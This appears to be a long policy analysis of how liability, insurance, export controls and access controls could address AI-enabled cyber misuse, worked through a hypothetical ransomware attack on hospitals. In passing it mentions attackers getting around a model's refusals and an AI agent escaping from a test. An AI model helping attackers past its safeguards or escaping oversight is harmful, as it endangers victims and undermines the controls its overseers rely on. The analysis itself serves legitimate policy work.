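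The 2025 bill would also make deployers liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authority, but they could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This is reasonable for a dentist who installs a chatbot with a hidden defect, but it could also excuse a reseller that carelessly never asked who its customers were, just because the developer can pay.

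Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a general duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). This duty could easily cover human misuse, because developers already expect some users to attempt cyberattacks. It would be harder to decide how much prevention the duty requires.

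### Florida's proposal

On 8 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots aid or abet crimes. He was already investigating OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that the proposal targets companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. These companies could face large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their activity in the state.

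Of the 2026 proposals, Florida's is the most clearly about human misuse, and it is not limited to agents. It could plausibly cover a model that wrote ransomware for a paying customer. It would apply less clearly to an agent that escaped from a test, because there might be no crime for the agent to aid. However, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) describes the targets as companies running chatbots that "engage in criminal activity", so a legislature could draft the law to cover both cases.

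The practical-control test identifies a sensible defendant. A company that hosts its own model controls all four things on Uthmeier's list, while the developer of an open-weight model loses control of deployment and safety settings once others download it. A reseller might control only deployment, so the law would have to specify whether partial control is enough for liability.

Florida would also need to decide whether to keep the usual rule that a helper is guilty only if they knew of the crime. If it did, the law would apply to few companies, since an automated filter can flag a request without any employee knowing about it. If it dropped the rule, a company could be guilty of a crime because one of its millions of customers had deceived it.

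### The administration's turn to liability

The Trump administration also embraced liability in autumn 2026. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump added that the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

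On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It threatened unspecified consequences, but a task force warning does not create a legal duty to report. Nine days earlier, Ohm had told senators that the law did not require AI companies to report when someone hacked their most advanced models or an adversary exploited them, according to 葉.

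Relying on existing law lets judges develop rules from actual cases. The policy writer Dean Ball defended a version of this approach in a draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), but combined it with transparency duties for developers. That combination is better than the administration's policy, because a court can judge carelessness more easily if the developer has had to publish what it does to prevent harm. Without new evidence rules, the administration's policy does not improve the Fresno wholesaler's position.

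| Proposal | Main defendants | Main test | Covers human misuse? | Covers unintended agent action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of the largest models | Reasonable care | Yes, for catastrophic harm | Yes, for catastrophic harm |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Negligence or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Possibly, as a design defect | Yes |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers of agents | Recklessness for operators, reasonable safeguards for developers | Probably, if an agent does the hacking | Yes |
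| CLAIM Act draft | Developers of agents | Harm caused by the developer's agent | Uncertain | Yes |
| Florida's proposal | Companies with practical control | Aiding or abetting a crime | Yes | Uncertain |
| Administration's policy | Anyone liable under existing law | Existing standards | No new coverage | No new coverage |

### Proving that the model helped

Suppose a criminal buys access to a hosted model through a reseller that fails to check his identity. He uses the model to plan a ransomware attack on a hospital group and write the code for it. The developer's monitoring system raises several alerts about his sessions, but the developer's staff ignore them. He enters the hospitals' network through a server that they failed to patch, and the hospitals lose $100 million.

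The hospitals must first connect the attacker to an account. The developer may know only that the requests came through the reseller's API key, so the hospitals also need the reseller's records of the customer's name, payment details, internet addresses and login times. A name alone proves little, as the ShinyHunters cases showed, because the account may belong to another victim whose key the attacker stole.

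The next evidence is the prompts and outputs, which show what the attacker asked for, what the model refused and how he got around the refusal. The police may find copies on his computer if he kept them, but usually only the host has a complete set.

Those records must then match traces on the hospitals' systems. The records might show the model producing a script at 2.14 am, and a hospital server might have logged the same script running at 2.31. Code that is only similar is weaker evidence, because a model can give two customers nearly the same answer. A prompt that contains the internal name of the hospitals' server is much stronger evidence, since few outsiders would know it.

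Proving that the help mattered requires comparing the attack with what the attacker could have done without it. Experts could rebuild the hospital network in isolation and have testers of similar skill attack it, some with the hosted model and some with the best open-weight model available at the time. If 16 of 20 attempts succeeded with the hosted model and six of 20 with the open-weight model, the hosted model would appear to have more than doubled the chance of success, which is roughly what a court would require.

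Twenty attempts is a small sample, though, so the true success rates could reasonably lie anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent with the model and from 12 to 54 percent without it. This may be enough for a civil court, which needs only the more probable answer, but a developer with a larger budget could run 200 attempts and get a different answer. The test also requires the developer to preserve the model and filters it was using at the time, because otherwise nobody can repeat the attack as it happened.

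Whether the developer was careless can be judged from when each alert appeared, how severe the system rated it, who opened it and what they decided. The hospitals also need to know how the developer handled other alerts, to show whether its staff missed a few or left the whole queue unread.

Using this kind of evidence in court can discourage people from writing things down. An engineer who emails a warning that the alert queue is too long creates a document that a victim may later show to a jury. The law can reduce this effect by treating a warning that the company acted on as evidence of care.

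### How long to keep records

Hosts often delete prompts long before a victim is ready to sue. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted most API prompts and outputs after 30 days. IBM's survey of data breaches that year found that organisations took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. If a hospital discovered an intrusion after six months, the host would usually have deleted the relevant logs already.

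Keeping every conversation for two years would be a bad rule, although it would be the easiest one and would match the period for suing under the CFAA. People tell models about their illnesses, marriages and employers' secrets, and a store of all those conversations would be very valuable to hackers.

A copyright case showed how strongly preserving evidence can conflict with protecting users' privacy. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. The general preservation duty ended that September, but until then OpenAI had to keep private conversations that had nothing to do with the case.

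A better rule would set different periods for different records:

- Hosts and resellers would keep account details, login times and payment records for two years.
- Hosts would keep the full text of sessions that their systems flagged for a serious cyber risk, with the alert's history, for the same period.
- They could delete other conversations after a month or two, unless a victim or the police asked them to preserve a particular account.

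This would have preserved the evidence in the hospital case, since the developer's system raised alerts. It would fail if the filters missed the attack, which is also when the victim has the least evidence of carelessness. A host could partly make up for this by keeping a digital fingerprint of each program its model writes. Investigators who found ransomware on a hospital server could check it against the fingerprints without reading anyone's conversations. An exact fingerprint would no longer match if the attacker changed a single character, so the method would catch only careless attackers.

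Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require providers of agents that act for users on online platforms to keep real-time records that the user can review, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. Those records would help a customer whose agent bought the wrong flight, but in a misuse case the user with the right to review them is the attacker. They would help a hospital harmed by the attack only if the law also let outsiders obtain them.

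### Presumptions against a party with no logs

American courts can already punish the destruction of evidence, but under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure a party must preserve electronic records only once it should expect a lawsuit. A judge may tell the jury to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party destroyed them to deprive the other side of them. A host that routinely deletes logs after 30 days, before it has heard of an attack, usually avoids these penalties.

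This gives a developer a reason to keep as few logs as possible. Suppose the developer's share of the loss is $15 million, and the hospitals have a 70 percent chance of proving it with logs and a 10 percent chance without them. The developer's expected cost is 0.70 × $15 million = $10.5 million if it keeps the logs and 0.10 × $15 million = $1.5 million if it deletes them.

A presumption could reverse the developer's incentive to delete logs. If the law required developers to keep these records and a developer did not have them, the court would presume that they showed what the victim alleges, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. If this raised the hospitals' chance of winning to 80 percent, deleting the logs would cost the developer an expected $12 million, and keeping them would be cheaper.

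The presumption needs two limits. The victim should first have to produce some independent evidence that the attacker used the company's service, such as a payment to the reseller or files on the attacker's computer. Otherwise any hacked business could sue every host with incomplete logs. The presumption should also apply only to records that the law required the company to keep, so that a host is not penalized for respecting a customer's privacy.

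Open-weight models remain a gap. If an attacker runs a model on their own computer, its developer never has any logs of the attack, and presuming the worst from the missing logs would amount to holding the developer liable for publishing the model.

### Dividing the hospitals' loss

Assume now that the hospitals have all the evidence and that the court lets them claim their full financial loss. The jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the attacker, who has no money, 15 percent to the developer that ignored the alerts, 10 percent to the reseller that skipped the identity checks, and 15 percent to the hospitals for the unpatched server.

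If each party pays only its own share, the developer pays $15 million and the reseller $10 million. The hospitals collect $25 million and bear the other $75 million, although the jury found them responsible for only $15 million.

Under joint and several liability, the hospitals may collect the whole recoverable loss from any liable party. Deducting their own 15 percent leaves up to $85 million. They will probably demand it from the developer, which can then ask the reseller to contribute. If the two companies divide the $85 million in proportion to their fault, 15 to 10, the developer ends up paying $51 million and the reseller $34 million.

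As a compromise, some courts and model laws divide the attacker's unpaid share among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. The remaining fault is 15 + 10 + 15 = 40 points, so the developer bears 15/40 of the loss, or $37.5 million, the reseller $25 million and the hospitals $37.5 million. The result is the same if a court leaves the attacker out of the calculation because it refuses to compare negligence with a deliberate crime.

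| Rule | Developer pays | Reseller pays | Hospitals bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $15m | $10m | $75m |
| Attacker's share spread over the others | $37.5m | $25m | $37.5m |
| Joint and several, less the victim's share | $51m | $34m | $15m |
| Any fault bars the claim | $0 | $0 | $100m |

All of these rules have some basis in American law. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, while many states have limited or abolished it. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, generally bar a negligence claim if the victim was even slightly at fault. The unpatched server could therefore cost the hospitals $15 million in one state and the whole $100 million in another, which is a good argument for a federal rule.

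There is a serious argument for making the developer and reseller cover the attacker's share. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, recommends this for a party that failed to protect someone from the very crime that occurred. Juries tend to give most of the blame to the criminal. If each party pays only its own share, a company whose job was to stop criminals therefore pays less when the criminal is more to blame.

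But the reseller's position shows why many states moved away from joint liability. The reseller was 10 percent at fault but could receive a demand for $85 million because the hospitals found it first. Spreading the attacker's share is the fairest of these rules for cyber misuse. It more than doubles what the hospitals collect and still leaves them a strong reason to patch their servers.

### The same case without logs

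If neither company kept logs, the hospitals probably collect nothing under any of these rules. They can prove that someone attacked them and that they had failed to patch a server, but not that the attacker used this model or that anyone ignored an alert. Joint and several liability does not help, because the hospitals must first prove that at least one solvent party was at fault.

The result is stranger if only the reseller kept records. Suppose its payment and connection data link the attacker to the hospital network, but no record shows what the developer's system detected. The developer drops out of the case, and the jury divides its 15 points among the others in proportion to their shares. The reseller's share rises to about 12 percent and the hospitals' to about 18. Because the reseller kept records and the developer did not, the reseller now owes about $12 million for its own share,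 or about $82 million under joint and several liability.

If the law includes a presumption against the developer, the reseller's records are enough to start the claim. The court presumes that the missing logs contained the ignored alerts. Unless the developer can rebut this, the court applies the original division of the loss. If the reseller has no records either, the hospitals need other evidence, such as the attacker's computer or a confession.

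### Negligence, strict liability and useful tools

The hospital case assumes negligence. Under strict liability, the hospitals would not need the argument about the alert queue, but they would still have to prove which model the attacker used and that it mattered.

Strict liability can cover damage that a criminal causes deliberately. In Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store to hide their theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies storing the explosives strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings, reasoning that thieves are one of the dangers of storing explosives. A cyberattack victim could compare a powerful hacking model to the explosives store, though explosives have far fewer harmless uses than a model that writes code.

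LaCasse reports that Ohm asked Congress to impose strict liability on developers and deployers for serious physical injury or death connected to an AI-related cyber incident. In the hospital case, strict liability would cover the death of a patient because the attack shut an emergency room, but not the hospitals' $100 million loss. This limit is sensible because the patient could do nothing about the risk, while the hospitals could patch their servers and buy insurance.

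Critics object that liability penalizes useful tools. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The objection is strongest when a tool has benefits that its developer cannot charge for. Suppose a feature for finding software flaws earns its developer $5 million a year and saves other people $50 million, but criminals also use it to cause $10 million in damage. A developer liable for all the damage would have a net loss of $5 million and withdraw the feature, even though the public gains far more from it than it loses.

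This objection is strong against strict liability for financial losses but weaker against negligence. Under negligence, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing for the remaining misuse, so it could keep selling the feature. The objection barely applies to liability for ignored alerts, because reading alerts makes the tool less useful only to the few honest customers whose work looks suspicious. However, it is hard to predict what a jury will find reasonable in a new field, so a cautious company may remove a feature that the jury would have accepted.

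### Safe harbours and damage caps

A safe harbour would reduce that uncertainty by protecting companies that meet stated duties. Since 2018, Ohio's safe harbour has given businesses that follow a recognised security framework a defence against tort claims that their poor security caused a data breach. A version for AI hosts could require identity checks for strong cyber tools, review of serious alerts within a set number of hours, and the records described above.

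In the hospital case, neither company would qualify for protection. If the developer had read the alerts and closed the account on time, it would have deserved protection even if the attacker then completed the attack with another model. Companies could technically fulfil their duties and still miss obvious attacks. Treating compliance as strong evidence of care, which a victim can rebut, would address this risk better than complete immunity.

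Under joint and several liability, a safe harbour can leave other defendants paying the protected company's share. If the jury assigned the developer 15 percent of the fault but the law protected it, the reseller could owe the whole $85 million. The statute should subtract the protected company's share from what the other defendants owe. This would reduce the reseller's maximum to $70 million and leave the hospitals to bear the remaining $15 million.

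A damage cap protects careless companies as well as careful ones. With a cap of $20 million per company, the hospitals would still collect $25 million if each party paid only its own share, because both shares are below the cap. Under joint and several liability, they would collect at most $40 million instead of $85 million. Caps make losses easier to insure, but they reduce compensation most in the largest attacks, when victims most need it. If a legislature adopts a cap, it should at least deny its protection to companies that knowingly ignored an attack.

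### Compulsory insurance and insurers' exclusions

If the reseller has only $2 million and each party pays only its own share, the hospitals would collect $17 million instead of $25 million. Compulsory insurance of $10 million would cover the difference, much as car insurance does when a driver has no savings. Insurers might also require identity checks before selling a policy, and they can charge more to a company with a long alert queue.

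Insurers, by contrast, have been moving to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Standard clauses that let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had earlier drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. Specialist AI policies exist, but a reseller with an ordinary policy may discover after an attack that it has no cover.

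The exclusions are understandable because one new way around a popular model's safeguards could lead to thousands of attacks in the same week. That makes the total cost harder to predict than for car crashes, which mostly happen independently. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base a price. If the law required insurance that nobody sells, small resellers would have to close, leaving the market to companies rich enough to insure themselves.

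The hospitals may have their own cyber insurance. If the insurer pays, it can usually take over their claim and sue the developer, so many lawsuits over AI misuse may in effect be disputes between insurance companies. Cover is less certain if a foreign state was behind the attack. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks, and proving who was responsible can take years.

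Nuclear power offers a model for losses too large for private insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is the limit of the owners' liability. The arrangement works partly because there are about a hundred reactors, all at known sites. An AI version could cover the few companies that host frontier models, but not the many people running open-weight ones.

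### A compensation fund

A compensation fund could pay the share of a loss owed by an attacker who cannot be found or cannot pay. Britain has had such a fund for road accidents since 1946, the Motor Insurers' Bureau. Insurers finance it, and it compensates people hit by uninsured drivers and now also by drivers who cannot be traced.

If the developer and the reseller paid only their own shares, and a fund paid the attacker's $60 million, the hospitals would collect $85 million. They could get no more than that under joint and several liability, and the reseller would not have to pay most of the attacker's share. A levy of 0.5 percent on hosts with combined yearly sales of $100 billion would raise $500 million a year, enough to cover the attacker's share in about eight such cases.

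Such a fund would have to decide which attacks to cover. A hospital often cannot show that its attacker used AI, whereas an injured pedestrian can easily show that a car was involved. If the fund required proof of AI use, it would turn away the victims who most need its help. If it paid after every ransomware attack, AI companies would also be paying for damage done with stolen passwords and ordinary malware. In that case, taxpayers would be a more logical source of money.

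A flat levy would also charge a careful host the same rate as one that never reads its alerts. The fund could set higher rates for hosts whose customers caused more claims, but it would need the same account records and session logs that a court would need. It should therefore give no discount to a host that cannot produce them.

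## Comparing the instruments: reach, side effects and innovation

Export and access controls act before an attack, and liability acts after one. Economists have long compared rules in advance with liability for dangers such as pollution and faulty products. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an article that a law journal published in 1984, identifies four factors that determine which approach works better:

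- who knows more about the risk, officials or private parties
- whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it
- how likely that party is to face a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Liability works well when a company understands its own risks, can pay damages and expects its victims to sue. If it cannot pay or expects to escape a lawsuit, liability gives it less reason to be careful, and a rule set in advance may work better. Shavell argued that the law broadly follows this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating many serious hazards to health and the environment.

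### Weak incentives and uniform rules

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put part of the argument into mathematical form. A company spends an amount x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) that it causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

A company that faces only liability minimises a different sum:

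x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Under liability, a company spends too little on preventing harm if some victims never sue or if the harm exceeds its assets, since it cannot pay out more than it owns. A regulator can order the company to spend more, but does not know how much harm each company could cause, so it sets one standard to suit the average.

Suppose misuse of a small AI host's model could cause $4 million in harm, and misuse of a large host's model could cause $196 million. If either host spends x million dollars on precautions, the probability of an attack is 1/(1 + x), so spending $9 million cuts it to 10 percent. Both hosts could pay for the full harm, but only a quarter of victims sue.

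| Rule | Small host spends | Large host spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1m | $13m | $30m |
| Liability alone | $0 | $6m | $38m |
| One standard for both | $9m | $9m | $38m |
| $1m standard plus liability | $1m | $6m | $37m |
| The same, if half of victims sue | $1m | $8.9m | $31.7m |

A single standard makes the small host spend far too much and the large one too little. Adding liability allows a much lower standard, because the large host then has its own reason to exceed it. Shavell showed that this combination is best when incentives are weak but not extremely weak. If q or y is low enough, no company does more than the standard requires, so liability prevents no further harm.

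In this example, adding a standard to liability saves $1 million, while doubling the share of victims who sue saves another $5.3 million. Giving victims better evidence could therefore do more to prevent attacks than a stricter rule.

### The four factors in cyber misuse

Hosts know most about misuse of their own services, while officials may know more about foreign front companies. Shavell extended his model to a case where only the regulator knows about a danger common to all the companies. If the companies underestimate the danger, they spend even less on care than they would under weak liability alone, and a rule can correct this. The National Security Agency's classified tests of hacking ability may reveal such a danger.

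Liability can also discourage companies from learning about risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that it knew of them, which may expose it to punitive damages. Car and chemical makers have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators can require them to test their products. He defends negligence as the main form of liability for AI, and argues that mandatory oversight before harm occurs is also urgently needed.

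A large developer could pay the damages from most ransomware attacks, but a small reseller often could not. Even the large developer might not have enough money to cover a catastrophe. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk of the catastrophe, while an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 percent risk.

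Moving to the advanced programme costs an extra $40 million and reduces the expected harm by $1 billion. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so under strict liability the upgrade reduces its own expected loss by $25 million, and it has no financial reason to upgrade. Under negligence, upgrading also makes the developer more likely to owe nothing. The law professor Gabriel Weil, writing in Noema, has instead proposed punishing developers for smaller harms that reveal a risk of an uninsurable one.

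The chance of a lawsuit, q, varies most with where the model runs. When an open-weight model runs on a private machine, no host keeps logs, so q is close to zero and Shavell's economic model favours rules that apply before release.

Liability is expensive per case. Only about half of the money that American defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, according to Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. A federal scheme for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85 percent. But courts only handle attacks that happen, while an identity rule costs money for every customer it covers. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* notes that this can make liability cheaper for very rare harms. Cyber misuse is common, so this argument is weak except for the largest attacks, which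 companies are also least able to pay for.

Scholars draw different conclusions from these factors. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, in Lawfare, give liability an important but secondary role and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Weil disagrees because liability directly addresses what he sees as the main problem, that developers impose risks on others without bearing them. His argument is persuasive in the case of a host that ignores alerts, but liability gives much less protection against attackers whose model nobody can identify.

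### Five attackers

The three instruments have very different effects on different attackers. The table assumes that each instrument is in force and that companies obey it.

| Attacker | Export control | Access control | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty criminal with a hosted account | Nothing, unless he is in a restricted country | Stops some and detects others | Compensates if the host was careless |
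| Ransomware group with an open-weight model | Delays future models | Delays the model's release; nothing afterwards | Rarely compensates |
| State service using false companies | Stops known fronts | Delays, and may detect | Compensates only if a host was careless |
| Insider at a vetted firm | Usually nothing | Detects | May compensate, through the employer |
| Thief of model weights | Delays use, by limiting chips | Nothing after the theft | May compensate if storage was careless |

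Petty criminals are the easiest to stop because having to give the host their name would deter many of them, although they can still get around the check with a stolen API key.

Chip controls and waiting periods can only delay a ransomware group that already has its model. Liability would be hard to establish because a victim would struggle to prove which model wrote the malware.

A sanctions listing or an identity check delays a state intelligence service only until it sets up another front company, and suing the state has almost no chance of success. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear a claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on a Maryland man's computer, because part of the alleged wrong happened abroad.

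The insider has already passed the identity check. An export rule might exclude his foreign colleagues but leave him, an American, with full access. Named accounts are much more useful, because a tier limited to 25 users gives investigators a short list of suspects.

Compensation is also more realistic in the insider's case, because the employer is known and may have money. Employers are not automatically liable for an employee's private crimes, so the victim would probably have to show careless supervision. Ramakrishnan cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let investors sue a bank over an employee's fraud, although their loss was purely financial. The majority relied on the allegation that the bank knew or should have known the employee might commit fraud. A security firm that ignored similar warnings about a tester could face the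 same argument.

Export law makes it a further offence for a thief to send stolen model weights abroad, but this is unlikely to deter someone who has already committed a serious crime. Security rules, such as the European Union's duty to protect the most capable models, address the theft itself. Ramakrishnan doubts that product liability covers the storage of weights, because the developer has not supplied anything to the thief. Negligence law could cover it, but a victim would have to show that the stolen copy was used in the attack.

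### Lost customers and foreign staff

Export controls could slow innovation by taking away sales that pay for research. The closest evidence comes from computer chips. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after new controls. It used the companies' statements to investors to decide which ones the controls had affected.

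After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, research spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the broader controls of October 2022, research spending rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at the others.

These figures do not show that the 2022 controls helped. The affected companies sold chips and equipment for AI data centres, and demand for those was growing very quickly, as CSIS acknowledges. Without the controls, their research spending might have grown more. The 2019 comparison is less affected by this problem, and it also shows no decline.

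The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, however, found that export controls had reduced the market value of American companies by $130 billion, according to CEPA, another think tank. Bank lending to those companies also fell, as did their profits and employment. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* described the bank's study as the only prominent one at the time to have measured the effect on the American chip industry. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a company can lose value and still protect its research budget.

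*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) gives a larger figure, estimating that American chip companies could lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year of a complete break with China. This is a model's prediction for a hypothetical break, so it is weak evidence about the effects of narrower controls.

Export controls may also strengthen foreign competitors. CEPA cites a study that found more high-quality innovation at Chinese technology companies after American controls on dual-use goods between 2007 and 2019. Some studies of Chinese companies that the Commerce Department put on its Entity List found more patents, while others found fewer.

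AI hosts could lose customers faster than chip companies did. A foreign software company can often switch to another model in days, but replacing an advanced chip is much harder. The chip controls also left most of the world market open, while an order like the one in June covers every foreign customer.

None of these studies measures the loss of foreign researchers, which the June order made an immediate problem for Anthropic. *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (Hoefer, 2025) predicts that broad controls would push research abroad but gives no data. Counting the researchers who changed employer or country after the order would be a good test.

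### Delayed releases

The most detailed evidence on liability comes from medical devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) follows 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020 and matches large groups of lawsuits with the companies' applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new devices.

While defending such lawsuits, a company was about 40 percent less likely to apply to introduce a new device in the same category. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Competitors in the category also introduced fewer products, though the effect was smaller. The decline did not spread to other categories, even closely related ones, and patenting did not slow. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended.

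Problems with a product might both attract lawsuits and discourage new versions, so Galasso and Luo looked for changes in litigation that had other causes. One such cause was the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which protected devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many claims under state law. Another was a reporting system that kept information about injuries from some devices out of the public database. Both analyses supported the original finding.

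A 40 percent fall is large, but it applies to the disputed category, not to innovation overall. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a pause in new hacking tools while its other products continued. The two would be harder to separate, though, because a model's hacking skill comes partly from general programming skill. A seven-year delay would also cover many generations of models.

Lawsuits can delay safety improvements. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because the change may suggest that the old design was defective. An AI developer often needs to add a filter within days of an attack. Courts should not treat the new filter as an admission of a defect, because that would give developers a reason to wait.

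Mandatory approval can cause delays too. Galasso and Luo cite Rogers, who associated deregulation with more new medical technologies, and Stern, who examined how uncertain rules may disadvantage the first company in a field. But in a study of coronary stents, Grennan and Town found that stricter quality requirements encouraged adoption by reducing buyers' doubts. For AI, these findings suggest that officials should publish the test before a developer has to pass it. They apply less to identity checks, which affect customers after release. The verification programmes for cyber models are too new for anyone to have measured their long-term effects.

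### Compliance costs and new companies

A compliance department that costs $2 million a year takes 0.02 percent of revenue at a host with $10 billion in sales, but 20 percent at one with $10 million. A rule that an established company can easily afford can therefore ruin a new one, unless a capability threshold exempts most small developers.

Liability can harm small companies even when they are not the defendants. Galasso and Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examines suppliers of polymers used in medical implants. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, injured patients sued its supplier, DuPont. Large suppliers then withdrew from the market because their possible liability was out of proportion to their profits from implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

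An AI developer is in a similar position when a start-up builds on its model. Suppose the start-up pays $50,000 a year, and there is a 1 percent chance that its customers will use the model to cause $20 million in damage. If the developer is liable for all of the damage, its expected cost is $200,000, four times what it earns from the start-up. It will raise the price, demand insurance or refuse the business. Developers are less likely than the polymer suppliers to leave the market, because selling access to models is their main business. But they could easily drop their smallest customers, and that is a good reason to limit a developer's liability for failures by a reseller that the developer could not have detected.

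### Testing and published research

Export rules can make it harder to test models for danger. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes this problem in tests of whether models could help make biological weapons. Many of the best testers are foreign, so showing them controlled information about a pathogen is a deemed export, which sometimes requires a licence.

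An export licence can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests in weeks. A developer may therefore exclude foreign experts, test less thoroughly or delay the model's release. In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about such "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". The problem is serious for military biological data, which has no exemption even for close allies, but less serious for ordinary dual-use information, much of which can go to more than 40 countries without a licence.

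Cyber testing is better protected in one respect, because researchers who objected to the Wassenaar controls won exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. An emergency order can still exclude foreign testers, as the UK's AI Security Institute found in June. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a standing exception for approved safety testers, with screening, records and audits. A similar exception would suit hacking tests.

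Export controls can also encourage testing, because a developer that may be responsible when its model gives controlled information to foreigners has a reason to check whether the model can produce such information. Whether the rules lead to more testing or less therefore depends heavily on whether companies can test without breaking them.

### Can liability promote innovation?

Liability can make an old, dangerous product less profitable and a safer replacement more attractive. News of lawsuits may also make customers willing to pay more for safety. In the 2024 study, Galasso and Luo found that devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries and by the text of patents.

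Earlier work also contradicts the idea that liability always suppresses innovation. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore of large American companies in the 1980s, in which higher liability insurance premiums were associated with more research spending. That is only a correlation, and companies with riskier products may need more of both. In a stronger study from 2017, Galasso and Luo compared states over time. Medical device patents fell significantly in states that reduced doctors' liability, compared with states that did not, probably because doctors had less reason to buy technology that reduced their risk.

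The argument from trust is weaker for cyber misuse. A patient who fears a faulty implant can choose a safer one, but a hospital has no say in which model its attacker uses. The developer's customer is the attacker, who would prefer fewer safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the general point that market pressure complements liability for accidents involving a company's products, but that it helps much less when the victims are outsiders.

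Liability for resellers could create some of the missing demand. A reseller that might have to pay for the damage from an attack would want a model with good monitoring, and could choose its supplier on that basis. Resellers are more like the doctors in the 2017 study than the patients, because the doctors bought the devices and also faced the lawsuits.

Insurance could also reward safety if insurers charged careful developers less, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt that they would. Most cyber insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, because checking its security properly is difficult and expensive. They rely on questionnaires, which may record that a company uses two-step logins but miss old accounts without them. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised these insurers.

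Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that ordinary insurance would probably fail in this way. He proposes requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. With so few clients, the insurer could inspect each one closely. This arrangement answers the objection about expertise better than a general insurance mandate would, but it would do little about routine misuse or small resellers.

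Liability also gives developers too little reason to do research that helps everyone. If one company invents a better way to detect malicious users and publishes it, its competitors benefit without paying. Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, concedes on the LawAI blog that liability does not solve this problem. Public funding for shared safety research would address the problem more directly.

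### How the instruments affect one another

Access controls can make liability much more effective, because a host that verifies customers and keeps logs creates the evidence that a victim needs. In the example of the two hosts, that evidence raises the share of victims who sue from a quarter to a half. Public information has a similar effect. The FDA's hidden injury reports led to fewer lawsuits, so a duty to publish serious AI incidents would probably lead to more.

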